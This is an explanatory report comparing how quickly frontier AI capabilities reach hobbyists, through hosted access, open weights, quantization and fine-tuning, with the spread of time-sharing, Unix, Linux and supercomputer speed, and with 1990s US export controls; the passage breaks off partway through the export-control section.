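# Hobbyist access to powerful AI models: how fast capabilities spread, compared with the history of computing

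## What access means and how a diffusion lag is measured

Hobbyist access is the ability of private individuals to use, run or change AI systems that only a few companies have the means to build. The most capable models at a given date, called frontier models, come from laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Cheaper and less restricted models follow, and the diffusion lag is the time it takes before a person at home can do what only the laboratory could do before. Computers spread similarly from institutions to homes between the 1960s and the 1990s, so their history offers a comparison.

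In this report, a hobbyist is a private individual acting without the money, staff or machines of a company, university or state. The definition depends on resources, not skill. A professional programmer counts when working at home on their own computer, but not when using an employer's machines. Hobbyists' budgets range from twenty dollars a month to several thousand dollars of equipment, so a claim about what they can do means little unless it specifies a budget.

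Governments watch the lag because it gives them time to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, describes it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) as a window in which defenders who already have the best models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had already pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that using a finished model costs vastly less than making one, so many more people can afford to misuse a dangerous model than to build it. They estimated at the time that other developers commonly matched a newly announced result within one to two years. If the lag is stable, forecasters can also use it to estimate roughly when individuals will have today's frontier capabilities, for good purposes as well as bad.

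The hobbyist's lag is only one of several, though. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that holding a model back delays only the people who have no other route to a comparable one. A state agency or an organised criminal group may steal a model's weights, copy its behaviour from its answers or buy access through a middleman, but most hobbyists have to wait for a public release. The hobbyist's lag is therefore likely to be longer than a well-funded adversary's, and it does not measure the time before anyone dangerous has the capability.

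### The parts of a model

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The numbers that set the strength of those connections are called weights. They are also called parameters, mostly when people count them (a "70-billion-parameter model"). Anyone with a copy of the weights and a large enough machine can run the model and change it.

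Training produces the weights. An algorithm adjusts them to reduce the model's errors on enormous quantities of text, images and other data. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. It needs far less computing than training, although recent "reasoning" models use more than earlier ones because they work through long intermediate steps before they reply.

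People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Many people call open-weight models "open source", which overstates their openness because most of their developers withhold the training data and training code. Outsiders can therefore run and modify these models but cannot rebuild them. Some developers attach licences that forbid certain uses. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that these licences restrict use very effectively, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

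Two techniques help powerful models reach small machines. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for instance, lets the model fit in a quarter of the memory, with some loss of quality. The most important memory is VRAM, the fast memory on a graphics card, which limits the size of model the card can run well. Distillation trains a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It needs only the teacher's answers, so it can work even when the teacher's weights are not public. Because the teacher must exist first, distillation can shorten the lag but cannot by itself put the student ahead.

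### Five levels of access

The five levels below run from least control to most. Price does not follow quite the same order.

With **hosted access**, the model stays on the developer's machines, and the user pays a subscription or a fee per token (a word or a piece of one). OpenAI listed its cheaper ChatGPT plans at $8 and $20 a month in January 2026, and its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists larger plans at $100, $200 and $500. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page offers that model to individual subscribers, and to programmers at $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received. At those rates, a long working exchange with 50,000 tokens in and 10,000 out would cost 80 cents. Frontier access at this level is therefore cheap, but the developer can monitor what people ask, tighten the safeguards, or end access entirely by banning an account or retiring the model.

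**Downloaded weights on rented machines.** The hobbyist copies an open-weight model onto a cloud company's computers and pays by the hour. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page shows a market price of $2.82 an hour for one H100, a widely rented Nvidia data-centre chip. The largest open models need several such chips at once. The updated version of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's price for a prepaid machine with eight H100s as $47.757 an hour. Four hours on eight chips would cost about $191 at Amazon's price, or about $90 at the index price. The cloud company can close the account, but the hobbyist can take the same weights to a competitor. But chips can be hard to get. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity had sold out across all types of chip by early 2026, and that the price of a one-year H100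 contract had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour in five months.

In a halfway arrangement, a company runs an open-weight model and sells its output by the token. AISI estimated from advertised prices that one long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far. If one company stops offering an open-weight model, another can offer it.

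No one can withdraw **weights saved on a user's own machine**. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their pages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual users, but this doesn't remove copies people have already saved. The developer also can't fix faults in those copies, because no one has to install the corrected version. Users pay for the hardware up front. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) puts a single H100 at $25,000 to $35,000, not including the server, so eight would come to at least $200,000. Most hobbyists use a consumer graphics card at a small fraction of that price and run whatever model fits in its VRAM.

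Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples, to add a skill or remove its refusals. It can be cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to turn Meta's LLaMA into Alpaca, an imitation of ChatGPT, by fine-tuning it on an OpenAI model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning the much larger DeepSeek-V3, and mentions researchers who needed as few as 1,000 examples. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, which they can withdraw, but no one can stop people from fine-tuning a model whose weights they have downloaded.

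**Training a model from scratch.** A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, compared with the tens of millions that Anderljung and colleagues gave in 2023. No hobbyist can come close to affording a frontier model, and the cost has been rising. People who train their own model depend on the firms that sell or rent out chips, but no developer can revoke their access to the model. In practice, an individual who wants frontier-like ability without depending on a closed service relies on a well-funded organisation to train a model and give the weights away.

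### Defining the lag

Let *a* stand for a level of access and *b* for a budget. The diffusion lag of a capability is

L(a, b) = T(a, b) − T₀

where T(a, b) is the date on which a hobbyist with budget b first has the capability at level a, and T₀ is the date on which it first existed anywhere.

A diffusion lag has to be measured for a specific capability. Commey dates access from the first moment someone can use an *adequate* substitute for a stated purpose, and notes that a model may be adequate for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. Commey also separates getting the weights from being able to use them, since a person may be able to download a very large model for free well before they can find chips to run it. T(a, b) is the later of these two dates.

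A hypothetical example shows how much the other choices matter. Suppose that in month 0 a laboratory finishes a model that can fix bugs in a large, unfamiliar program without help. The laboratory uses the model internally until month 4, then sells access to subscribers at $200 a month, and adds it to the $20 plan in month 7. In month 10 a rival publishes the weights of a model that can do the same job but needs eight data-centre chips to run. In month 19 someone releases a version small enough to run on a good home computer.

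| Level of access | Budget | First available | Lag from completion | Lag from public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | $200 a month | Month 4 | 4 months | 0 |
| Hosted | $20 a month | Month 7 | 7 months | 3 months |
| Rented machine | $100 an evening | Month 10 | 10 months | 6 months |
| Own machine | $300,000 | Month 10 | 10 months | 6 months |
| Own machine | $3,000 | Month 19 | 19 months | 15 months |
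| Training from nothing | $3,000 | Not yet | Still running | Still running |

All of these are correct measures of how long diffusion took, and they range from zero to nineteen months, excluding the last row. For someone who insists on owning the machine, budget alone changes the lag by nine months.

A less obvious problem with the starting date is that secrecy makes a lag measured from public release look shorter. Suppose the laboratory had never released its model. The first public release would then be the rival's, in month 10, and the lag for the $3,000 home computer would drop from fifteen months to nine, even though nobody at home would have gained access any sooner. Most measurements have to use release dates anyway, because outsiders seldom learn when a laboratory finished a model.

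Real cases have the same problem. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and Google's sister company DeepMind announced a stronger one, Gopher, in December 2021. The announcements were nineteen months apart, but Anderljung and colleagues count seven months because Gopher's documentation suggests that DeepMind had developed it by December 2020. Split launches are a more recent complication. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 for general use together with Claude Mythos 5, a related model with stronger cyber capabilities and restricted access. Approved users could use Mythos 5 on launch day for things Fable 5 will not do, but hobbyists still had to wait.

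### Lag and gap

Studies that compare models by benchmark (a standard test with a score) use a narrower version of the definition. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the months from the date any closed model first reached an open model's score to the open model's release. This lag does not measure the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between the frontier and what hobbyists have on a single date, and yaroslavvb warns readers against confusing the two.

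The two can move separately. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 five months earlier, so the lag was at least that long. The gap to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7, was about six points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4, and the gap widened to nearly eight points while the lag had grown by three days. (Epoch AI's averages for the first five months of 2026 were four months and 8 points, with the four months becoming six under a stricter rule for what counts as catching up.)

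The link between them is simple if the lag is constant. Write F(t) for the frontier's score at time t. Someone who is always L months behind has the score F(t − L), so the gap is

G(t) = F(t) − F(t − L)

which is just the progress the frontier made in the last L months. If the frontier gains one point a month, a six-month lag means a gap of six points, this year and next. If the frontier speeds up to three points a month, the same six-month lag means eighteen. A steady lag is therefore no evidence that hobbyists are keeping up in ability. When progress accelerates, they fall further behind on the scale while staying equally far behind on the calendar.

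When a follower stays a fixed time behind the leader, how much the capability gap grows depends on how sharply progress accelerates. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a period in which AI increasingly does AI research. Its capability scale runs from 0 (a system that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (a system better than human scientists in every field). At full speed, the climb from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, and the second half of the scale takes only about the last three. For a follower exactly three months behind, the paper's equation and values give a gap of 0.04 at month 3, 0.12 at month 12 and 0.51 at month 18, a twelvefold increase with no change in the lag. The values come from a scenario, not measurements, so the twelvefold figure only illustrates the mechanism.

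Gan also defines a third quantity, which people easily confuse with the lag: catch-up time, or how long the leader could stop completely and still be ahead. It is longer than the lag whenever the follower lives partly off the leader's discoveries, because there is less left to borrow as the follower gets closer. In the simplest version of the model the follower's own research covers a fixed distance *a* each month, and borrowing closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. Starting from a gap G₀, catching up takes

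T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months. With a lag of six months and borrowing that supplies about four fifths of the follower's initial progress, T* comes to twelve months, twice the lag. Gan has two rival countries in mind. For hobbyists the quantity *a* would have to stand for the research of the companies that publish open weights, since hobbyists do next to none at this scale, and if those companies stopped doing their own research the formula would put no limit on the wait.

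## How computers and operating systems reached hobbyists, 1961 to the 1990s

In 1961 only people at a few laboratories could type a command into a powerful computer and get an answer within seconds. By the early 1990s a student could do it at home, on a computer they didn't have to share, with an operating system that cost nothing. An operating system is the program that runs other programs, divides memory and processor time among them, and manages their files. People who expect AI to move from data centres to private homes often have this period in mind.

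### Time-sharing at MIT

Around 1960, programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) punched their programs onto cards, handed them to an operator and came back hours later for a printout. Tanenbaum (2016), a computer scientist who later studied there, recalls in *Lessons Learned from 30 Years of MINIX* that a single misplaced comma could waste those hours.

The Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) cut the wait to seconds by switching the machine rapidly from one user to the next, so that each seemed to have the computer to themselves. Fernando Corbató, Marjorie Daggett and Robert Daley began designing it in the spring of 1961 and had a demonstration running by November, with four typewriter terminals on an IBM 709. When one user's turn ended, the system copied that user's program to magnetic tape and loaded the next user's. MIT opened CTSS as a regular service in the summer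 of 1963, and by then people could also dial in by telephone.

*The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011) puts the price of the IBM 7094 that came to run CTSS at about $3.5 million. The machine served up to about 30 people at once, so it cost nearly $120,000 per simultaneous user. Van Vleck, who helped run the system, says cost was the only reason for sharing.

MIT also needed changes to the processor, which IBM made to special order. IBM added a timer that could interrupt a running program, registers that confined each program to its own stretch of memory, and a second mode of operation in which users' programs could not control the disks or terminals directly. Without these changes, one user's mistake could have overwritten everyone else's work and the operating system. Home computers did not get such protection for another twenty years.

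In 1964 MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, began work on a larger successor called Multics, intended to serve hundreds of users around Boston. Corbato writes in *Multics* that the main changes to General Electric's processor were the addition of paging and segmentation, two ways of managing memory that became important to hobbyists much later. MIT opened Multics to paying users in October 1969, several years late. The computer that ran it from 1972 had a list price of about $7 million, according to Multicians, a website about the system's history.

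### Unix and its licences

When Bell Labs withdrew from Multics in 1969, its programmers were going to lose the best interactive system they had used. Ritchie (1980), in *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System*, writes that his colleague Ken Thompson had written a space-travel game that cost about $75 in computer time per play on the laboratory's large machine. Thompson found a little-used PDP-7 minicomputer, moved the game to it and then wrote a small operating system for it, which became Unix.

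In 1970 the group asked for a newer minicomputer, the PDP-11, which cost about $65,000, roughly a tenth of what they had asked for the year before. It had 24 KB of memory and no memory protection, so any faulty test program could easily crash the whole machine. By late 1971 three typists were preparing patent applications on it while the programmers worked. In 1973 the group rewrote the kernel, the core of the operating system, in a new language called C. Earlier versions had been specific to one type of processor, but C made it much easier to move Unix to others.

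According to *A Repository of Unix History and Evolution*, an antitrust settlement at first barred AT&T from any business except communications services, so it licensed Unix royalty-free. Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices* describes a December 1974 contract with a Dutch university. The university paid a $150 administrative fee for the source code (the form of a program that people write and can alter) and had to keep the code and its methods secret from outsiders. Tanenbaum gives the fee as $300, but the contract is better evidence. Institutions other than universities paid $20,000, according to a 1975 network notice quoted in *Western Electric "Research Unix" License Contacts*.

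Private individuals could not get a cheap Unix licence, but few could have used one. A computer able to run Unix cost at least $60,000 in 1975, four hundred times the university licence fee.

As Unix spread, AT&T tightened the terms. In 1977 John Lions, who taught in Sydney, wrote a line-by-line commentary on the source code, and hundreds of universities began teaching from it. In its 1979 licence for the next version, AT&T forbade anyone to teach from the code or write a book about it. That year it also announced that academic institutions would pay $7,500 per processor, according to USENIX, the Unix users' association. Bell Labs' 1983 price list gives a fee of only $400 for universities. The two figures probably cover different uses, since the 1984 list has a separate charge of $16,000 for universities that used Unix for their own administration.

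### Computers at home

Hardware prices were falling fast. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold the PDP-8 minicomputer for $18,000 in 1965. In January 1975, the magazine *Popular Electronics* featured on its cover the Altair 8800, a computer kit that sold for under $400. The Altair used Intel's 8080 microprocessor, an entire processor on one chip, and came with 256 bytes of memory. It had no keyboard or screen, so owners entered programs by flipping switches and read the results from a row of lights.

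That March, enthusiasts in California began to meet as the Homebrew Computer Club, where they compared machines and swapped programs, including a version of the BASIC programming language that Bill Gates and Paul Allen had written for the Altair. Gates objected in an "Open Letter to Hobbyists" in February 1976. He complained that fewer than one Altair owner in ten had paid for BASIC. He said that the computer time used to develop it was worth more than $40,000, and that royalties from hobbyists came to less than $2 per hour of work.

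So one hobbyist could already pass a finished program to another in an evening, if they had the same kind of machine. Hobbyists had to wait much longer for an operating system like Unix that their machines could run.

Gary Kildall wrote CP/M, the first widely used operating system for microcomputers, by himself in the mid-1970s. It kept files on floppy disks and ran one program at a time for one user. Nothing stopped that program from overwriting CP/M itself. MS-DOS, which most buyers of IBM's personal computer (PC) used from 1981, had the same limits.

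Gordon Bell, who had designed several of DEC's machines, noticed in 1972 that a new and cheaper class of computer appeared about once a decade. Each class had its own components, software and uses, while the older classes stayed on sale at roughly the same prices. This pattern became known as Bell's law, and the minicomputers of the mid-1960s and microcomputers of the mid-1970s fit it well. But the law is about when a cheaper class arrives, and it can take many more years for that class to do what the older one did. The Altair came out thirteen years after the CTSS demonstration, and its owners could run nothing like CTSS on it.

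### What the Intel 386 added

By the mid-1980s, memory size was no longer the main obstacle. Tanenbaum designed Minix, a small Unix-like system, for an IBM PC with 256 KB of memory, nearly as much as the 288 KB or so in MIT's 7094. But the PC's processor, the Intel 8088, had no memory management unit, the circuit that checks and translates every memory address a program uses.

On a processor with this circuit, programs use virtual memory addresses, which the processor converts to real ones using a table that the operating system keeps for each program. If a program tries to access an address that its table does not allow, the processor interrupts it and hands control to the operating system. This memory protection prevents a faulty program from overwriting other programs' memory.

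Paging uses the same tables. The operating system divides memory into blocks of a fixed size (4 KB on the Intel 386) called pages. When memory runs short, it can move a page to disk, mark it as absent in the table, and load it back when a program next uses it. Programs can then use more memory in total than the machine physically has, and no program needs an unbroken stretch of physical memory.

Intel's 286 processor, which IBM used in its PC AT of 1984, had memory protection but no paging, and its memory segments were limited to 64 KB. The 386, which followed in 1985, added paging and raised the segment limit to 4 GB. Compaq's first 386 PC cost $6,499 in 1986, which was still expensive for a private buyer, but other manufacturers were soon selling cheaper ones.

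In *Porting UNIX to the 386*, Jolitz and Jolitz (1990) set out to move Berkeley Unix, the University of California's much-extended version of Unix, to ordinary PCs. Berkeley Unix relied on paging and one large, continuous range of addresses. The 386 chip could provide both once they made its segments so large that programs could ignore segmentation. They estimated that about 65 percent of all 32-bit computers could run the ported system.

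### Minix, 386BSD and Linux

Tanenbaum started Minix in 1984, when he was teaching in Amsterdam and AT&T's licence no longer let him use the Unix source in class. He worked on it in the evenings and at weekends for about two years. A programmer at his university helped by adapting the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run). From 1987 his publisher sold Minix for $69, with a manual and nearly all of the source code. IBM PCs started at $1,565. In InformIT's *Some Notes on the "Who wrote Linux" Kerfuffle, Release 1.5*, Tanenbaum recalls that by then a Unix licence for teaching cost a university $300, and a commercial licence cost $28,000.

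Minix users soon asked for more features. Tanenbaum mostly refused, because he wanted students to be able to understand the whole system and run it on cheap hardware. He also expected that either Berkeley or the GNU project, which was writing a complete Unix-like system, would soon release a free Unix for serious work.

William and Lynne Jolitz began their 386BSD project in the summer of 1989. They gave their first version to Berkeley in December 1990, and in 1991 Berkeley released as much of its system as it believed to be free of AT&T's code. The release lacked several parts of the kernel, and *Porting UNIX to the 386* (Jolitz and Jolitz, 1992) describes how the Jolitzes replaced them. They read manuals and textbooks, including Tanenbaum's, to learn what each missing part did, and examined how the rest of the kernel called it. Then they wrote the part from scratch and tested it as an ordinary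 program before putting it into the kernel.

The company BSDI added the missing files to Berkeley's release and began selling the completed system in January 1992 for $995, including source code. BSDI advertised it at 99 percent off the price of AT&T's equivalent (McKusick, 1999, *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix*). AT&T sued BSDI and the university in 1992, and the parties settled in 1994.

Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, bought a 386 PC in January 1991, largely to run Minix. The PC had 4 MB of memory, about fourteen times as much as MIT's 7094, and a 40 MB disk, slightly larger than the one all CTSS users had shared. In April he started writing his own operating system, using Minix and GNU's compiler, and on 25 August he announced it to other Minix users as "just a hobby". In 2004 Tanenbaum defended him against an accusation of copying, writing that Torvalds had learned a great deal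 from Minix but had written the Linux kernel himself.

Linux's competitors cost money. Softpanorama reproduces a post in which Tanenbaum lists Minix at $169, Berkeley's 4.4BSD at $800, and a commercial Unix clone called Coherent at $99. He believed Berkeley's system, which was more mature and already had many users, would have taken Linux's place if the lawsuit had not delayed it, and he didn't think price was the real issue.

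### From supercomputer to desktop

Raw speed is easier to compare than operating systems, since it is debatable whether Linux in 1991 matched CTSS or Unix. Since 1993, TOP500 has ranked the world's supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a test in which the machine solves a large system of linear equations. Speed is measured in flop/s, the number of floating-point operations (such as adding two decimal numbers) per second. The test requires 64-bit arithmetic, which stores each number to about sixteen significant digits.

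In June 1993 the top-ranked supercomputer was a CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s (billion floating-point operations per second). In *Supercomputers*, Meuer and Gietl put a powerful notebook computer on the same chart at 70 gigaflop/s in early 2012, about eighteen and a half years later. They also say notebooks had become six times faster in four years. At that rate, a notebook would have passed the CM-5 in the second half of 2011, so the lag was closer to eighteen years.

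When the notebook caught up with the fastest supercomputer of 1993, Japan's K computer held the record at 10.51 petaflop/s (10.51 million billion calculations per second). It was about 150,000 times as fast as the notebook.

Comparisons that mix different kinds of arithmetic make the lag look shorter. ASCI Red, the leader in June 1997, was the first machine on the list to exceed one teraflop/s (a thousand gigaflop/s). Eleven years later, in June 2008, AMD sold a $299 graphics card, the Radeon HD 4870, with an advertised speed of 1.2 teraflop/s, but that figure was for 32-bit arithmetic, which is less precise and faster than 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's $999 GTX Titan of February 2013 was one of the first consumer cards to pass one teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes the lag nearly sixteen years. Even that is probably too short, because manufacturers advertise theoretical maximums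 and Linpack results are lower.

The length of the lag also depends on the type of device. Meuer and Gietl compare the Cray-2 supercomputer of 1986, which cost about $22 million, with Apple's iPad 2 of 2011, which cost $500 and had two thirds of the Cray's speed. That is a lag of twenty-five years for tablets, but by Meuer and Gietl's growth figure, a good notebook of early 2008 already ran at about 12 gigaflop/s, several times faster than a Cray-2.

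### How the dates change the answer

Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had its Alto running in 1973. The Alto was a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, and it soon had overlapping windows. Xerox made around 2,000 Altos but never put them on general sale. The Alto's commercial successor, the Star, cost more than $16,000 in 1981, and Apple's Lisa cost $9,995 in 1983. Apple's Macintosh followed in January 1984 at $2,495, with 128 KB of memory, the same as a basic Alto.

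The table gives a conventional lag for each case and another that is just as easy to defend.

| Capability | Institution | Hobbyist | Lag | With other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | CTSS demonstration, November 1961 | Linux announcement, August 1991 | Nearly 30 years | About 18 years, to CompuServe's home service in 1979 |
| Unix | First version at Bell Labs, 1969 | Linux announcement, August 1991 | 22 years | About 9 years, from the 1974 university licence to Coherent in 1983 |
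| Graphical computer | Xerox Alto, 1973 | Macintosh, January 1984 | 11 years | About 15 years, from Douglas Engelbart's public demonstration of the mouse in December 1968 |
| Top supercomputer's speed (64-bit) | CM-5, June 1993 | Notebook, early 2012 | 18½ years | Nearly 16 years, from ASCI Red to a graphics card in 2013 |

The shorter lag for time-sharing is the time until people at home could rent access to a large computer. CompuServe began selling them this access in 1979, mostly in the evenings, when its business customers had left. That was twelve years before home users could run a comparable system of their own.

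The range is even wider for Unix, which took between nine and twenty-five years to reach hobbyists, depending on which dates are used. Three former students of the University of Waterloo wrote Coherent, a Unix-like system, in two years, and their company was selling it by 1983. It was good enough that Tanenbaum began writing Minix on a home PC running it. Hobbyists who only wanted to use a Unix-like system could buy Coherent, but the company did not release the source code, so those who wanted to study or change the system had to wait for Minix or Linux. Someone who insisted on a finished product might not count Linux until version 1.0, in March 1994.

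The choice of cases also introduces a bias, because people remember Unix, Linux and the Macintosh for their success. Multics took longer to reach hobbyists. Honeywell sold a few dozen systems and cancelled the product in 1985, and the source code became public only in 2007, at least 38 years after Multics went into service. Multicians' *Multics timeline 1965-2014* reports that a simulator now runs it on ordinary home computers. Capabilities that never reached hobbyists have no end date and drop out of tables like this one, so the average lag looks shorter than it was. There is some bias the other way too, because a table of lags leaves out things that hobbyists had first, such as VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, which came out on the Apple II in 1979.

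Luck also affected when the successes came. Minix ran perfectly on a simulator but kept crashing on real machines for no apparent reason, and Tanenbaum nearly gave up. Then a student mentioned a rumour that the 8088 sent out an undocumented signal when it got hot. The rumour was true, and Tanenbaum fixed the problem at once. He thinks he would otherwise have abandoned Minix, and that Linux would then never have existed.

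### Why it took so long

Most of the delay was probably the time it took for component prices to fall. Intel introduced the 386 sixteen years after Unix and six years before Linux, and 386 machines took several years to become cheap enough for students. Unix-like systems such as Coherent and Minix could run on less capable chips, but without memory protection.

Writing the software took much less time. Coherent took three people two years, and Minix took one person about two years of spare time. Torvalds announced Linux about five months after starting work on it, although the system was still primitive. In his InformIT piece, Tanenbaum argues against the idea that one person couldn't have written a Unix-like kernel. He counts five individuals or small teams, starting with Thompson, who had independently written a Unix kernel or something close to one before Torvalds began.

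Standard parts made each of these efforts useful to more people. IBM had built its PC largely from components that anyone could buy, and other manufacturers copied the design, so Torvalds could write for one kind of machine and reach owners of many brands. People who bought PCs to run MS-DOS also paid for the mass production that made 386 machines cheap, so it is hard to separate the effects of falling prices from those of standard parts.

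Licences both helped and hindered access. AT&T's cheap early terms let a generation of students learn how Unix worked, but its later restrictions led Tanenbaum to write a replacement. Its lawsuit then held back Berkeley's system for about two years. Sharing source code saved time at every stage, since Torvalds learned from Tanenbaum's code and other programmers began improving Linux as soon as he released it. Governments also restricted exports of fast computers, but those rules did little to keep an American or a Finn from buying a PC.

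### How far the analogy with AI holds

Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, likens today's AI to the mainframe period, when users at terminals depended entirely on a central machine. Ahn expects much of AI to move onto personal devices as small models improve and phones and laptops gain chips designed to run them, but accepts that companies will keep training the most advanced models centrally.

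In 1991 hobbyists could make an operating system as well as run one. To write Linux, Linus Torvalds needed a PC, some textbooks, free tools and spare time. A hobbyist can't train a frontier model, even with unlimited spare time, so people who have their own copy of a model's weights still have to wait for a company to publish the next one.

The comparison between time-sharing and hosted access works better. In both cases, users rent part of a machine they could not afford to buy, on the owner's terms. In the early 1960s, IBM gave MIT its largest computers or sold them at a discount, and kept one of the three daily shifts for itself. According to Walden and Van Vleck's history, IBM's president raced yachts, and MIT's operators had to stop whatever was running whenever a request arrived to calculate the boats' handicaps.

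Hosted AI models, however, have reached individuals much sooner than the history of computing would suggest. Home users waited about eighteen years for rented time-sharing, whereas AI companies often sell a new frontier model to individuals for $20 a month on the day they announce it. Some writers go further and argue that AI has reversed the usual order, reaching individuals before institutions.

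For models on a hobbyist's own machine, the largest difference is that they are easier to copy. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in about eleven hours. Free programs to run it already exist. A hobbyist who wanted Unix in 1980 could not legally copy AT&T's code and had no machine to run it on, so someone had to write a new version for cheaper hardware. Altair BASIC is a closer parallel to a published model than Linux is, because it was finished, expensive to produce and easy to copy. The Jolitzes could reconstruct the missing parts of a kernel from manuals and textbooks, but nobody could reconstruct a model's weights that way. If every developer kept its weights private, hobbyists would have no equivalent of Minix except what they could distil from a hosted model's answers.

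Hobbyists who want to run powerful AI models also have to wait for affordable hardware, but the scarce component is different. PC owners in 1985 had about as much memory as CTSS had used, but their machines lacked the circuit to protect it. Today's graphics cards have suitable circuits but often too little VRAM for the largest models. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit arithmetic, while AI models run well on 16 bits or fewer, so the sixteen to eighteen years it took to match a supercomputer can't simply be applied to AI.

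What hobbyists are trying to match also changes faster in AI. Time-sharing was a fairly fixed goal, and someone who could edit a file and compile a program at home in 1991 had what they needed, however fast supercomputers had become. The same is true of someone who uses an AI model to summarise letters, but not of someone competing with people who have the newest model, as in attacking and defending computer networks.

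purplesyringa, in *Programming used to be free* (2026), draws the opposite lesson from the same history. purplesyringa learned to program as a child on outdated computers, with free tools and no money, and worries that AI will return programming to the 1970s, when only institutions could afford the best equipment. Free compilers still worked on poor hardware. A slow computer might take five minutes over a job instead of two, but an AI model is practically unusable on a machine without enough memory. The post's figures for software prices around 1990 are rough, as its author admits, though the $1,000 it gives for BSDI's system agrees with McKusick's $995.

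The comparison with the 1970s is exaggerated on price, since $20 a month is very little next to a $65,000 minicomputer. But purplesyringa is writing about people who cannot pay anything, such as a child without a bank card. Linux and the GNU compiler were free and ran on the old computers these people already had. Neither a subscription to a frontier model nor a free model that needs a new graphics card replaces that.

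## Export controls on fast computers and encryption

In the 1990s the United States tried to keep fast computers and encryption software from spreading abroad. Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The two cases form a rough natural experiment because the same government restricted both in the same years, but fast computers were bulky and expensive, while anyone could copy software for free. The experiment is rough because nobody knows how either technology would have spread without the controls.

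### Rating computers in MTOPS

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) traces the computer controls back to 1949, when the United States and its allies set up a committee called CoCom to keep Western technology from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. By then factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the US Commerce Department gave up controlling models like the IBM PC-XT. It then had to distinguish supercomputers from ordinary computers. At first officials did this by name, using a list of the ten or so fastest models that they kept jointly with Japan.

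In 1991 the two countries replaced the list with a speed threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A computer's rating depended only on its hardware. It was the number of operations the processors could in theory perform each second, adjusted for the length of the numbers they handled and, to a lesser extent, for the speed of the machine's internal connections. The first threshold was 195 MTOPS, slightly above the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1976 supercomputer. Faster machines needed a licence, which could come with conditions such as 24-hour surveillance or audits of the programs they ran.

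From January 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Buyers in Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, while the government practically banned sales to Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea. Most of the argument was about Tier 3, a group of about fifty countries including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The table shows the fastest computer American companies could sell to Tier 3 without a licence. The first two rows give the general limits before the tiers existed. Some of the military limits took effect about six months after the date shown.

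| Date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted seven revisions to the export limit and a nearly thousandfold rise in eight years (*Export Controls*, 2002). The limit therefore doubled about every ten months, much faster than home computers improved. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, only thirty to sixty times the 1992 limit. The rest of the rise was due to larger machines with many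 processors, and to manufacturers who wanted to sell them.

### Why ordinary processors kept overtaking the limit

A new microprocessor cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and only makers of personal computers and workstations (powerful desktop machines for engineers) bought enough chips to pay for it, so supercomputer builders began using the same chips. By 1995, according to Goodman and colleagues, a single-processor workstation matched or beat a single-processor supercomputer of the late 1980s. Manufacturers had also begun putting many of these chips in one box, and the speed of such machines rose about a hundredfold in three years.

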